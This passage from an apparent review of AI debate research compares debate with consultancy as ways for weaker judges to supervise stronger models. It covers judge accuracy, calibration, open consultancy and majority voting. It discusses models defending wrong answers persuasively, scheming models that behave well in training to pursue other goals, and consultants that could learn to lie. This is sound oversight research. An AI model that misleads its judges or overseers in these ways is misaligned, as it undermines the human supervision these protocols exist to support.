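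Results with a stronger judge support the first condition. When the researchers gave the large Qwen pair's transcripts to Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the critic, debate's lead over consultancy fell from 14 points to 3.3. Macro-F1 barely changed in debate (0.833 with the weaker judge and 0.837 with the stronger). It rose from 0.692 to 0.805 in consultancy, where the stronger judge could find most of the errors without a critic.

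The wording of the judge's prompt also mattered. The original instructions to distrust the proposer's defence and construct its own checks sometimes led the judge to invent bugs in correct programs. With a simpler prompt, the original Qwen judge did much better under consultancy, and debate's lead halved to 7.3 points, which Elasky's team considers the more reliable estimate for this pair. With both the simpler prompt and the stronger judge, the lead was 1.9 points and no longer statistically significant. The team did not try the simpler prompt on the grid puzzles, where the two largest gains occurred.

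The successful judges' macro-F1 ended up within 3 points of the critic's, and they made a similar number of errors. In the Gemini debates, for instance, the critic endorsed a wrong solution 8.3% of the time and the judge accepted one equally often. A judge could achieve this by simply adopting the verdict of a better-informed critic. The high rates of checking suggest that these judges did more than that, but the experiment did not test this rigorously. The prompts for the programming problems described a collaborative review in which both models could win, so the critic had little reason to mislead the judge. A judge that followed a dishonest critic this closely would repeat the critic's errors.

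### People and models judging claims about technology

Carro and colleagues tested debate on factual claims about ten technologies, including nuclear fusion, quantum computers and supersonic aircraft. They wrote ten questions about each, and Claude Opus 4.5 debated every question twice, with the order of the arguments swapped. Debates had three rounds, with at most 100 words per speech. The judge answered each question before and after reading the debate, and its first answer served as the direct-answering baseline.

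Each debater also had to defend a broader claim. For example, the debater arguing that US policy in the 1970s focused on exploratory research had to maintain that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Someone who had never heard of Concorde might believe this, but a language model would probably judge it false.

People who judged a debate alone improved, but there were only 92 of them, too few for their final accuracy of 57.6% to be clearly better than guessing. The individual changes of mind are stronger evidence. The counts below were calculated from the percentages that Carro's team reported.

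| Judge and protocol | Correct before | Correct after | Wrong answers corrected | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% | 5 of 28 (18%) | 17 of 162 (10%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4, consultancy | 84.4% | 76.6% | 7 of 30 (23%) | 22 of 162 (14%) |

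After consultancy, people changed their answers about equally often whether they had been right or wrong, as one would expect if they simply followed the consultant. After debate, people who had been wrong were about three times as likely to change their answers as those who had been right, so people could tell the better side from the worse, though not reliably.

Claude Sonnet 4 abandoned correct answers in debate at almost the same rate as people did. But it started with nearly six times as many correct answers as wrong ones, so even a low rate of abandonment led to more new errors than corrections. Part of the contrast between people and models therefore comes from their starting points. Claude also corrected a smaller share of its wrong answers than people did, although 28 wrong answers are too few to measure that share precisely.

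GPT-5.2's gain was the only significant improvement among the models that judged without a planted belief. Accuracy rose from 92.9% to 96.0% for Gemini 3 Flash and hardly changed for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. The three small open-weight judges became less accurate, and Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, slightly below chance.

Carro and colleagues instructed judges to begin with either a true or a false belief about the technology, so that debate would have more wrong answers to correct. This lowered the five commercial judges' starting accuracy to between 50% and 54%. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro to 60.1% and GPT-4o to 60.9%, but left the other three within about 2 points of their starting accuracy. These figures are hard to interpret because the prompt told each judge to answer from its assigned viewpoint, but also to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge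 that kept a false belief may only have been following instructions.

The researchers also grouped people who had read the same debate into panels of three and took a majority vote, which was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Panels made up of copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with planted beliefs improved only from 50.5% to 53.8%, which was not a significant change, and enlarging them to seven did not help. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and a majority vote cannot correct a mistake that most of the panel makes.

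### Possible reasons for the disagreement

Carro's team suggested that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, rather than when the judge has to revise a belief. No text was hidden from their human judges, but the debaters knew facts about fusion or exoplanets that the judges did not, so the judges were in much the same position as one who cannot read the story in QuALITY. The language models had probably been trained on those facts, so they had less to learn from the debate and more correct answers that it could overturn.

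Tasks also differ in how easily a judge can check an argument. A judge can test a critic's claim that a program fails on a particular input, but cannot check a debater's description of US aviation policy in the 1970s without knowing the history or looking it up. This difference cannot explain all the results, since the PrOntoQA exercises contain all the premises a judge needs, and Gemini 1.5 Pro still made logical errors on them. Newer judges may also be better at checking. In 2024, asking judges to reason before their verdict did not help, whereas the judges that gained most in 2026 worked through the solution themselves. No experiment has run both generations of judges on the same debates, so this explanation is untested.

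The difference in protocols may also help explain why the gains on code and grids were larger than those in the 2024 study. If the experimenter assigns opposite answers to two debaters, they will disagree on every question, so the judge learns nothing from the disagreement. The critic in Elasky's experiments was free to agree, so its objection was evidence that something was wrong, and a judge could benefit from that evidence without following the critic's argument.

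Comparisons are also difficult because the baselines measure different skills. In the 2024 study, a judge working alone chose between two given answers. In Carro's experiments, the judge did the same, then saw the question again after the debate. In the experiments on code and grids, the main baseline was a judge assessing one proposed solution, which can be much easier than producing one. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5% of the grid puzzles, but it assessed proposed solutions correctly about 76% of the time without seeing any arguments. We can't infer from a gain over that baseline how much debate would help a judge choosing between two answers.

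Faulty answer keys may add to the confusion, because debaters are good at finding ambiguities. In earlier experiments on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, judges had a false-positive rate of 90% with debate and 30% when they saw only the solution. Elasky and colleagues traced this to vague instructions and faulty tests, which marked reasonable programs as wrong. An automated review found problems in 57% of the tasks. The ambiguous TruthfulQA questions are a milder case of the same problem. Carro's team wrote its own statements about technology and did not have experts verify them, so some errors in that study could also come from the answer key.

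None of these differences explains why GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 moved in opposite directions, since they judged the same debates under the same protocol and started at almost the same accuracy. Carro and colleagues suggest that Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close in ability to the debater to benefit, but they did not vary the gap directly, and GPT-5.2 is not a much weaker judge. The results for the two gpt-oss models are similarly puzzling. The larger one solves more programming problems but is no better at recognising a wrong solution. Under Elasky's conditions, this is why debate failed for that pair, but the conditions do not explain why the larger model's extra skill did not make it a better critic.

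## Why the consultancy baseline affects the comparison

Debate has done better than consultancy in most comparisons so far, but part of its lead comes from how researchers set up the consultant. In most experiments, they assign it the wrong answer on half of the questions, whereas a model consulted in practice would usually defend the answer it thought was right. Elasky and colleagues instead had their proposer defend its own solution.

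### A judge who believes everything

The assigned consultant stands in for a worst-case version of RLHF and gives the judge the same 50/50 starting point as in a debate. Kenton and colleagues acknowledged that this probably makes consultancy easy to beat. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argued more bluntly that a win for debate over this baseline only means that hearing both sides is better than hearing one side that is wrong half of the time.

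If a consultant is assigned the right answer half the time, a judge who always believes it scores 50%. If the consultant chooses which answer to defend, the same judge can score much higher while still contributing nothing. In the 2024 DeepMind experiments, the consultant, Gemini 1.5 Pro, chose the right answer on 88% of the questions with a hidden text, so this judge would score 88% on them.

For a judge with some skill, accuracy depends on p, the share of questions on which the consultant defends the right answer:

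accuracy = p × (share of right answers accepted) + (1 − p) × (share of wrong answers rejected)

The judge in Fleming's replication accepted 97.5% of the right answers and rejected 32.5% of the wrong ones. The table compares that judge with one that accepts every answer, assuming both rates would stay the same if the consultant chose which answer to argue for.

| Judge | Assigned consultant, right 50% of the time | Open consultant, right 88% of the time |
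|---|---|---|
| Believes everything | 50% | 88% |
| Fleming's judge | 65% | 89.7% |

The judge's skill adds 15 points of accuracy with the assigned consultant. With the open consultant it adds less than 2, and it could easily have lowered accuracy instead. When 88% of the consultant's answers are right, rejecting some of them raises accuracy only if the judge rejects wrong answers at more than 7.3 times the rate at which it rejects right ones. A judge below that ratio would score higher by accepting every answer.

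### Roger's case for open consultancy

In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) argued that researchers should let the consultant choose its side and check that debate improves on this form of consultancy. Roger proposed a training method in which the model picks an answer and justifies it, a weaker judge states how likely that answer is to be right, and the model receives that probability as its reward. After training, the supervisor takes the model's choice as the answer.

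Open consultancy is supposed to work even if the model is scheming, meaning that it behaves well in training in order to pursue other goals later. Training rewards the model for defending whichever answer it can make more convincing, so it learns to defend the truth when the truth is easier to argue for. If the two answers are equally easy to argue for, an open consultant can always defend the wrong answer, while an assigned consultant is right half of the time. Roger responded that a supervisor who knew the answers were equally easy to argue for should toss a coin instead of consulting a model.

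Roger also described situations in which open consultancy would beat debate. Suppose the true answer is slightly more convincing on average, but the judge's reaction to any single argument is very noisy. If the average scores are 0.1 for the true answer and −0.1 for the false one, each with a standard deviation of 1, the true side wins only about 56% of debates. An open consultant that cannot predict the noise does best by always defending the true answer, so its choice is always right. Roger called some of the assumptions unrealistic, including that an argument is just as convincing when presented alongside an opposing one.

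Open consultancy may also have an advantage on questions that need long calculations. An open consultant can finish a calculation and then choose the side the result supports, whereas a debater with an assigned answer has little reason to start a calculation that may help its opponent.

Roger gave a 70% probability that open consultancy with reinforcement learning would beat both debate and assigned consultancy on QuALITY. The open-consultancy experiments described below used only prompting, so they do not test that prediction.

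### Objections from debate researchers

In a comment on the post, a researcher from the earlier debate experiments defended the 50/50 assignment. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge can defer to it and score 90% "while not supervising it at all". The experiments were meant to measure how much useful information a judge gets from each protocol, and a difference is easier to detect when the judge starts with none. The researcher added that debate can be open too, since a model trained on debate verdicts would also learn to choose the answer most likely to win, so the fair comparison is between open consultancy and open debate. Roger agreed that debate has the same benefit when its verdicts are used as rewards, and accepted assigned consultancy as a baseline for researchers trying to improve debate.

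Another commenter objected that the protocol affects how convincing an argument is. A capable model could write one plausible argument that √3 is rational and another that it is irrational. A judge who sees only one might accept it, whichever it is. In a debate, the judge has to choose between them and can use each to test the other. Roger conceded that debate would probably work better for very capable models, but thought only experiments could show when the difference begins to matter.

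The choice of baseline depends on what the supervisor needs. Someone who wants correct answers from a model that is usually right should ask whether debate beats open consultancy, because believing the model takes almost no effort. For safety, the important cases are those in which the stronger model is wrong or trying to mislead. If these cases are rare, they have little effect on overall accuracy. Kenton's team considered it most important that a weak judge notices when the stronger model is wrong. Roger expressed a similar view in a comment on the team's summary of its results, describing open consultancy as a way to extract a model's beliefs rather than to catch its mistakes.

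### When the chosen answer is wrong

Kenton and colleagues split their open-role results by whether Gemini 1.5 Pro had chosen the right answer. When its answer was right, judges were somewhat more accurate in open consultancy than in open debate. When its answer was wrong, judges in open consultancy usually accepted it, while judges in open debate were much more likely to reject it.

The overall scores hide this benefit. On the tasks with a hidden text, open consultancy was more accurate overall. On the other tasks, the two protocols were about equal for the strongest judge, and weaker judges did worse with debate. The share of right choices helps to explain the pattern:

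| Tasks | Model's choice right | Points debate must gain on wrong choices for each point it loses on right ones |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | 88% | 7.3 |
| Text only, nothing hidden | 84% | 5.3 |
| Images | 71% | 2.4 |

The more often the model is right, the harder it is for better error detection to raise overall accuracy. A developer might still tolerate lower overall accuracy, since accepting wrong answers does more harm in training than rejecting correct ones.

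In July 2024, Kenton's team corrected the open-role results. The original code had selected the consultant's sessions using the weak judge's own answer to each question instead of the consultant's. With the correct sessions, weak judges' accuracy in open consultancy rose to roughly that of the consultant answering alone, which is what they would have scored by always accepting the consultant's answer.

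The team reused assigned-role sessions, so the judge did not know which side the model preferred. The results therefore measure how well judges detect mistakes that a model already makes, not which answers a model would choose after being trained to convince the judge.

Reusing the sessions revealed a weakness in the assigned baseline. The assigned consultant is wrong far more often than a real adviser would be, but its errors are easier to catch. When consultants defended wrong answers, judges were less accurate in open consultancy than in assigned consultancy. Kenton and colleagues suggested that this was because a model chooses wrong answers mainly on hard questions, while random assignment also makes it defend wrong answers on easy ones.

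### People who know the model is usually right

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied open consultancy with human judges. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports one's existing beliefs. A judge who knows that a model is usually right may look for reasons to agree with it. The 50/50 assignment largely removes this problem.

In the first of two experiments, 192 people each answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. Its own answer was right on three of the four questions. Everyone could question the model, and half first read its arguments for both answers.

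Accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% afterwards, significantly below the 75% that people would have scored by always accepting the model's answer. Final accuracy was 73% for people who had read both arguments and 69% for those who had not, and the planned tests showed no significant benefit from the arguments. In an exploratory analysis, people who had read both arguments were more accurate when the model was wrong (p < 0.001), without a matching loss of accuracy when it was right. This partly agrees with the results for model judges in open debate, who also detected errors better but became less accurate when the model's answer was right.

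Recchia's team also read the 72 conversations in which people reached the right answer although the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the model had switched to supporting the right answer. In 40, people had drawn out contradictions, pieced together the right answer from the model's replies, or both. Looking for contradictions would be much less useful against a model that could keep a false story consistent.

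In the second experiment, 106 freelancers had more time and could use outside sources. For each of 48 questions, they read GPT-4's chosen answer and its argument, then researched online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so the freelancers were about as accurate as if they had always accepted them. After the research, they were also more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong.

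Earlier work was more encouraging. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues reported that people who talked to a language model outperformed both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that on factual exam questions, people did worse if the conversation went beyond one exchange. Some of the original gain may have come from people answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest. That strategy stops helping once the model knows everything the judge knows.

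### Persuasive consultants and persuasive debaters

Debate's advantage over consultancy can also grow as models become more persuasive. On QuALITY, Khan and colleagues found that selecting the most convincing of several drafts lowered the judge's accuracy in consultancy but raised it in debate.

Part of the fall results from the design of the assigned baseline, in which the consultant argues for the wrong answer in half of the sessions. If the consultant persuades the judge in every session, the judge must be wrong half the time. If it persuades the judge in 80% of sessions, accuracy cannot be higher than 70%, because at least 30 of every 100 sessions end with the judge accepting a wrong answer. A debate between two copies of one model has no such limit, because one copy always wins and it can be the one with the right answer every time.

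The rest of the fall occurred because selection helped consultants with wrong answers more than those with right ones. Khan's team suggested that models trained with RLHF already argue well for correct answers, so selection has more room to improve their deceptive arguments. Adding rounds, by contrast, made consultants with wrong answers less persuasive. More capable judges were barely more accurate in consultancy.

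Roger drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same data. Even after heavy selection, consultants persuaded the judge more often when they had the right answer. A consultant that wanted only to persuade and could choose its side (an open consultant) would therefore usually do best by defending the truth. Khan's team measured the decline in accuracy with consultants that had to defend wrong answers, so accuracy might not decline with open consultants.

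Outside QuALITY, it is less certain that judge accuracy in debate rises with debater skill. Kenton and colleagues ranked their five debaters by how often they won debates consisting only of opening statements. Judge accuracy rose with this ranking on the tasks with a hidden text, but not clearly on the others. Best-of-4 sampling seemed to make Gemini 1.5 Pro more persuasive without significantly improving the judge's accuracy. The team called this a mildly negative sign for training, because best-of-N sampling approximates training with less compute.

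### Measuring the incentive to tell the truth

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues proposed a measure that does not depend on how often the consultant is right. They argued that a protocol can score well on judge accuracy without providing any supervision. In their example, OpenTrust, the model chooses an answer and the judge believes it with certainty. In a quick test on grade-school mathematics, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to defend the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so OpenTrust would score above 90%.

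Their alternative, the agent score difference, compares what a model earns by arguing for the true answer with what it earns by arguing for the false one:

agent score difference = log p(true) − log p(false)

p(true) is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after the model has argued for it, and p(false) is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after the model has argued for that one. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logs is about 0.29, and the model does better by arguing for the true answer. The two probabilities come from separate sessions, so they need not add up to 1. Under OpenTrust both are 1, so the difference is zero however often the model is right.

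In a simultaneous debate between identical debaters, the judge reads the same transcript whichever side the model takes, so p(false) is 1 − p(true) and the measure gives the same information as the judge's score. In consultancy, the measure and the score can differ widely.

The researchers tried the measure on 100 grade-school mathematics questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and three stronger models as debaters and consultants. Some of these models had a calculator. For the results below, they replaced the logarithms with a score based on squared errors that ranges from −2 to 2.

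| Protocol | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| One argument, no questions from the judge | 1.23 |
| Direct answering | 1.24 |
| Debate | 1.37 to 1.42 |

Debate has a much larger lead over consultancy than over direct answering, where its lead is modest. The scores correspond to an average probability for the right answer of about 81% when the judge works alone and 85% after a simultaneous debate. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues concluded that questioning a consultant makes a judge easier to manipulate, because the judge did far better with a single argument and no questions. However, the consultant's prompt also included a statement that its arguments did not have to be correct, which the single-argument prompt lacked, so the questions may not be the only cause of the difference.

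The measure is closely related to Roger's argument, because a positive difference means that the truth is easier to argue for, which open consultancy requires. Consultancy's average scores are positive but small, so the false answer may still be easier to defend on some questions, and a model trained as an open consultant could learn to lie on those. Pallavi Sudhir's team recommended that future studies also look at the worst score differences, because even one dangerous action that the judge fails to catch could be catastrophic.

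## How well a judge's confidence matches its accuracy

A judge that misses an error does less harm if it reports low confidence, because a supervisor can then set the verdict aside or get a second opinion. A judge is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. The judge is overconfident if fewer are correct and underconfident if more are.

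The match between a judge's confidence and its accuracy is usually measured with the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the judge's stated probability that its verdict is right and the outcome, which is 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better, and a judge that always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose three judges each decide 100 debates and get 76 of them right:

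| Stated confidence | Brier score | Accuracy on the 60 most confident verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 76% every time | 0.182 | About 76% |
| 98% every time | 0.231 | About 76% |
| 90% on 60 verdicts (54 right), 55% on 40 (22 right) | 0.153 | 90% |

If a judge answers 76 of 100 questions correctly and always reports 76% confidence, its Brier score is 0.76 × 0.24² + 0.24 × 0.76² = 0.182. If it always reports 98% confidence instead, its score is 0.76 × 0.02² + 0.24 × 0.98² = 0.231, and nearly all of that comes from the 24 errors.

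The judge that always says 76% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help in choosing which verdicts to check. The last column shows selective accuracy, which is accuracy on the verdicts that remain after removing the least confident ones. Coverage is the share that remains. Selective accuracy at a given coverage depends only on how the judge ranks its verdicts by confidence, so an overconfident judge can still do well if it is less confident when it is wrong.

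Calibration matters when someone uses a judge's confidence score without adjusting it, for instance by choosing a threshold on one sample and applying it to another. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (2026) measured calibration outside debate, in model judges assessing coding attempts. The average gap between predicted and observed success ranged from 5 to 37 percentage points across judges and conditions, so a threshold that suits one judge may fail for another.

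### Getting a confidence level from a model

Researchers can read a model judge's confidence from its token probabilities. If the judge has to answer "A" or "B", they take the probability it assigns to each letter and rescale the two to add up to 1. Khan and colleagues did this with GPT-4-Turbo. The method needs only one call to the model, but the probabilities also reflect any bias toward one letter. The team expected GPT-4-Base, a version without chat training, to be better calibrated, but it had such a strong position bias that it always chose A.

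A simpler method is to ask the judge to state its confidence as a number. This works with any model, but the number may not track accuracy. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, the small open-weight judge Gemma 3 4B reported an average confidence above 93 out of 100 in every condition. In one condition, its accuracy fell from 61.5% to 28.4% during the debate while its confidence rose slightly, from 93.8 to 94.3.

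Researchers can also sample the same judge several times and use the share of votes as its confidence, as Kenton and colleagues did with eight votes in their 2026 training study. Eight votes allow only nine confidence values. More seriously, vote shares measure consistency, so a judge that makes the same mistake every time will have full confidence in a wrong answer. Adding other models helps only if they make different mistakes. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026), which compared model judges' ratings of debate systems, found that ratings from judges in the same model family were especially correlated.

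### People and GPT-4-Turbo judging the same transcripts

Khan's team let human judges on QuALITY state a confidence of up to 95% in their chosen answer. The judges were underconfident in debate, but better calibrated than in consultancy. When the team excluded debate verdicts with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and the judges were right on 94% of them. Since accuracy on all the questions was 88%, the excluded verdicts must have been right about 77% of the time, more often than the judges expected.

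Debate was more accurate than consultancy at every confidence threshold. Judges also differed less from one another in accuracy and Brier score when they judged debates. Most of the variation in consultancy came from sessions where the consultant defended the wrong answer. Julian Michael, a co-author of the earlier study with human debaters, reported in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that judges in that study were also better calibrated in debate.

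GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident on the same transcripts under every protocol. It came closest to good calibration in debates where a human judge had asked questions, probably because it could read the human's comments. Its confidence was still somewhat useful for ranking verdicts, since debate was more accurate than consultancy at every level of coverage. But in consultancy, even its most confident verdicts were not very accurate, so a stricter confidence threshold would not have made them reliable.

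The contrast between people and the model depends partly on their confidence scales. A person who said 95% every time and was right 88% of the time would be overconfident by only 7 points. The model's token probabilities can come arbitrarily close to 100%, which leaves more room for overconfidence.

### Verdicts that change with the order of the answers

A judge that picks a different answer when the two answers swap places is right in exactly one of the two orderings, so a well-calibrated judge should be about 50% confident in such cases. Khan's team found that GPT-4-Turbo was usually less confident when its verdict changed, but in "25% of the total cases" the model reversed its decision and was still over 98% confident.

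The paper does not define that total, which could be all transcripts or only those on which the verdict changed. The second reading fits better because the surrounding analysis concerns changed verdicts. The accuracy figures do not rule out the first, since accuracy could still have been as high as 87.5% if a quarter of all verdicts had changed in this way, and the judge achieved only 76% in debate.

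The Brier score penalizes confident errors most heavily. If a judge gives opposite verdicts at 98% confidence when the presentation order is swapped, its average score is 0.48, almost twice the 0.25 it would get by answering 50%. Researchers can avoid this penalty by averaging the probabilities from the two orders. An answer given 98% in one order and 2% in the other then gets 50%, which correctly shows that the judge has no stable opinion.

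The order of the arguments also had a large effect on the small judges tested by Carro and colleagues. Without planted beliefs, Llama 3.1 8B was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the correct answer came first and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma 3 4B, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. Each judge must therefore have changed its verdict on at least 40% of the debates when the order changed. Most of Gemma's fall in accuracy after debate comes from debates in which the correct side appeared second. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant order effect when the researchers tested it with planted beliefs.

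### Training a judge to be less trusting

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael needed a calibrated judge because they planned to use its confidence as a training reward. If a judge gives almost every winning speech 98%, a better speech gets almost the same reward as a mediocre one. When they asked GPT-4-Turbo to state probabilities, its answers were overconfident and poorly calibrated.

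The untrained judge also agreed with the consultant too often, 72% of the time even before the consultant had any training in persuasion. The judge in Khan's experiments agreed with the strongest consultants over 90% of the time, and Michael called it "way too exploitable by consultancy" in a talk. Agreeing 90% of the time limits accuracy in assigned consultancy to 60%, so some of debate's large lead over consultancy with model judges came from that particular judge's tendency to agree with the consultant. This tendency may also have exaggerated the harm done by more persuasive consultants.

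Arnesen's team fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo as a judge on 851 debate transcripts and 760 consultancy transcripts from the experiments by Michael's and Khan's teams. They trained it to predict the human judge's verdict and confidence, from 50% to 100%, rather than the correct answer, and about 10% of those human verdicts were wrong. For the consultancies from Khan's experiments, the training data included only the first round of speeches, although the human judges had given their verdicts after the third. The team recognised that this might harm calibration, but the trained judge's calibration was close to ideal.

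The judge was trained to write its confidence as a number, but the best-calibrated measure of its confidence was the probabilities it assigned to the two debaters' names. Before training, these probabilities had clustered near 0% and 100%. On held-out transcripts, the trained judge was more accurate and better calibrated than the original in both debate and consultancy.

With this judge, accuracy on QuALITY was 77% in debate and 68% in consultancy, averaged over versions of the debaters and consultants from different stages of training. The 9-point gap is much smaller than the 22 points Khan's team found with its model judge, but the comparison is loose because the debaters and consultants here were much smaller models.

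Arnesen's team narrowed the gap further by averaging the judge's probabilities from two consultancies, one for each answer. Suppose the judge gives answer A 85% after hearing a consultant defend it, and gives answer B 75% after hearing another consultant defend that. If the sessions are scored separately, the judge accepts both answers and is right in one of the two. The second session implies a probability of 25% for A, so the average for A is 55%, and the judge chooses A. If the judge tends to believe every consultant to the same degree, averaging cancels out that bias. Averaging raised accuracy to 72%, closing 4 of the 9 percentage points, although the judge never compared the two sets of speeches directly.

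Calibration on one set of speakers did not fully carry over to another. The trained judge accepted answers from the first version of the team's own consultant only 36% of the time, although the consultant defended the right answer in half of the sessions. The researchers suspected that the judge was used to human and GPT-4-Turbo consultants and found the weaker model's speeches unconvincing. The judge had previously been too trusting, but it was too sceptical of this consultant, at least until training made the consultant more persuasive.

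### Human confidence on claims about COVID-19

People judging debates are not always underconfident. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block bacteria and viruses less well than surgical masks. Half of the judges held mainstream beliefs about the disease and half were sceptical. GPT-4o was both debater and consultant, with access to reference sources. The judges could ask questions over three rounds, and they gave a verdict and a confidence rating before and after each session.

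| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 448 | 448 |
| Accuracy before and after | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Brier score afterwards | 0.231 | 0.335 |
| Brier score for always stating the final accuracy | 0.210 | 0.240 |

The last row, calculated from the accuracy figures, gives the score of a judge who is right as often as the human judges but always states the same confidence. The human judges scored worse than this under both protocols, and in consultancy they scored worse than someone who always said 50%. They were overconfident under both protocols, especially when their confidence was above 80%, but less so in debate than in consultancy.

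The scores are approximate because people may not have treated the 0–100 rating as a probability. Rahman's team classed ratings from 0 to 40 as low confidence, but on a true-or-false question, someone who is less than 50% sure of an answer should choose the other one. In the Brier score, a rating of 20 counts as a prediction that the verdict is probably wrong, but the person may only have meant that they were guessing.

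The researchers also measured whether judges' confidence moved towards the truth, counting confidence in a right answer as positive and in a wrong one as negative. After debate, this measure rose by about 15 points for both mainstream and sceptical judges. After consultancy, it rose by 6.9 points for sceptical judges, which was not statistically significant, and fell by 12.6 points for mainstream judges (p = 0.05).

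Strong initial confidence only partly protected people from a misleading consultant. Among those who started with the right answer and a confidence of at least 70, 26.7% abandoned it after consultancy, compared with 13.1% after debate. Debate's advantage in final accuracy was largest among people who started with low confidence, of whom 76.7% were right after debate and 56.4% after consultancy.

The team repeated the comparison with model judges. GPT-4o reached 69.8% accuracy in debate, about the same as people. When it was given a participant's demographic profile and beliefs, it reached 78.5% if the debaters also had that information and 77.3% if they did not. Every judge was more accurate with debate than with consultancy, by as much as 19 points for the small model Qwen2.5-7B. The main results for these judges cover accuracy and agreement with people, so they do not show whether debate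 also improved the models' calibration.

### Confidence before and after a debate

Carro and colleagues recorded judges' confidence as well as their accuracy on claims about technology. The table leaves out judges with planted beliefs. The last column is average confidence minus accuracy, so a positive number suggests overconfidence.

| Judge and protocol | Accuracy before → after | Confidence before → after | Gap before → after |
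|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3 → 57.6 | 58.2 → 67.9 | +16.9 → +10.3 |
| People, consultancy | 51.3 → 48.8 | 57.4 → 73.4 | +6.2 → +24.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3 → 78.9 | 86.0 → 84.7 | +0.8 → +5.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, consultancy | 84.4 → 76.6 | 85.1 → 81.5 | +0.7 → +4.9 |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9 → 90.4 | 87.2 → 87.1 | +2.4 → −3.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, debate | 92.9 → 96.0 | 96.1 → 96.9 | +3.1 → +0.9 |

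Consultancy made people much more confident without making them more accurate. Debate also raised their confidence, but their accuracy rose faster, so the gap between the two narrowed. As in Rahman's experiment, the confidence rating was not strictly a probability, because people who had no idea could reasonably have chosen 0, which the scale defined as "not at all confident", rather than 50. The change in the gap is therefore more informative than its size.

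Debate did not have the same advantage with Claude Sonnet 4, whose gap widened by about the same amount under both protocols. Average confidence looks reasonable for all the commercial judges, but it can match accuracy even if a judge is equally confident in its right and wrong verdicts. GPT-5.2's confidence hardly changed while its accuracy rose by more than 5 points, so a supervisor watching only its confidence would have missed the improvement.

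Filtering verdicts by confidence helped less in the experiment by Carro's team than in Khan's, which used QuALITY. Carro's team pooled the verdicts that people gave after a debate, before any discussion with other judges. Accuracy was 61.3% overall, 74.0% for verdicts with a confidence of at least 75, and 75.0% for those with at least 85. Only 27.6% of the verdicts had a confidence of at least 85. In Khan's experiment, a threshold of 75% kept more than twice that share, and 94% of those verdicts were correct.

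When researchers planted a false belief in model judges, the judges tended to be more confident when they were wrong than when they were right. The researchers measured how often a randomly chosen right verdict had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50% means confidence is uninformative. Among judges on panels, the figure was 83% to 89% for those with a true planted belief and only 10% to 37% for those with a false one. Agreement with the planted belief added 10.0 points of confidence, while being right added 3.5. The prompt had told these judges to answer from the planted viewpoint, so the effect is larger than it would be with an ordinary mistaken belief. The experiment still shows that filtering by confidence can remove the right verdicts when a judge starts from a false assumption.

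### Majority votes among judges

Combining several verdicts is another way to deal with an unreliable judge. When Khan's team combined three votes from GPT-4-Turbo, accuracy in debate improved, but adding more votes did not improve it further. In consultancy, voting lowered accuracy by up to half a point, probably because it reinforced the judge's tendency to believe the consultant.

Combining votes from different people was more useful. In Khan's human experiment, each question received four to eight verdicts per protocol. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence raised accuracy in debate from 88% to between 95% and 98%, which was higher than counting the votes equally or taking the most confident judge's answer. The test had 47 questions, so each question changes accuracy by about 2 percentage points. The researchers did not determine whether the gain came from cancelling out judges'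 mistakes or debaters' mistakes.

Carro's team found a smaller benefit from weighting. Panels of three people were right 65.3% of the time with weighted votes and 62.5% with equal ones, a difference of two panels out of 72. With seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, weighted votes were right 63.1% of the time before the debate and 62.1% after it, so the debate did not improve accuracy.

When human judges discussed a debate afterwards, their average confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1 but their accuracy stayed at about 62% to 63%, so their confidence became a less useful guide to their accuracy. Accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% when three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus. In panels of seven judges drawn from several models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Those judges also had different demographic profiles in their prompts, so the gain may not come only from the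 mixture of models.

### Studies that score only the verdict

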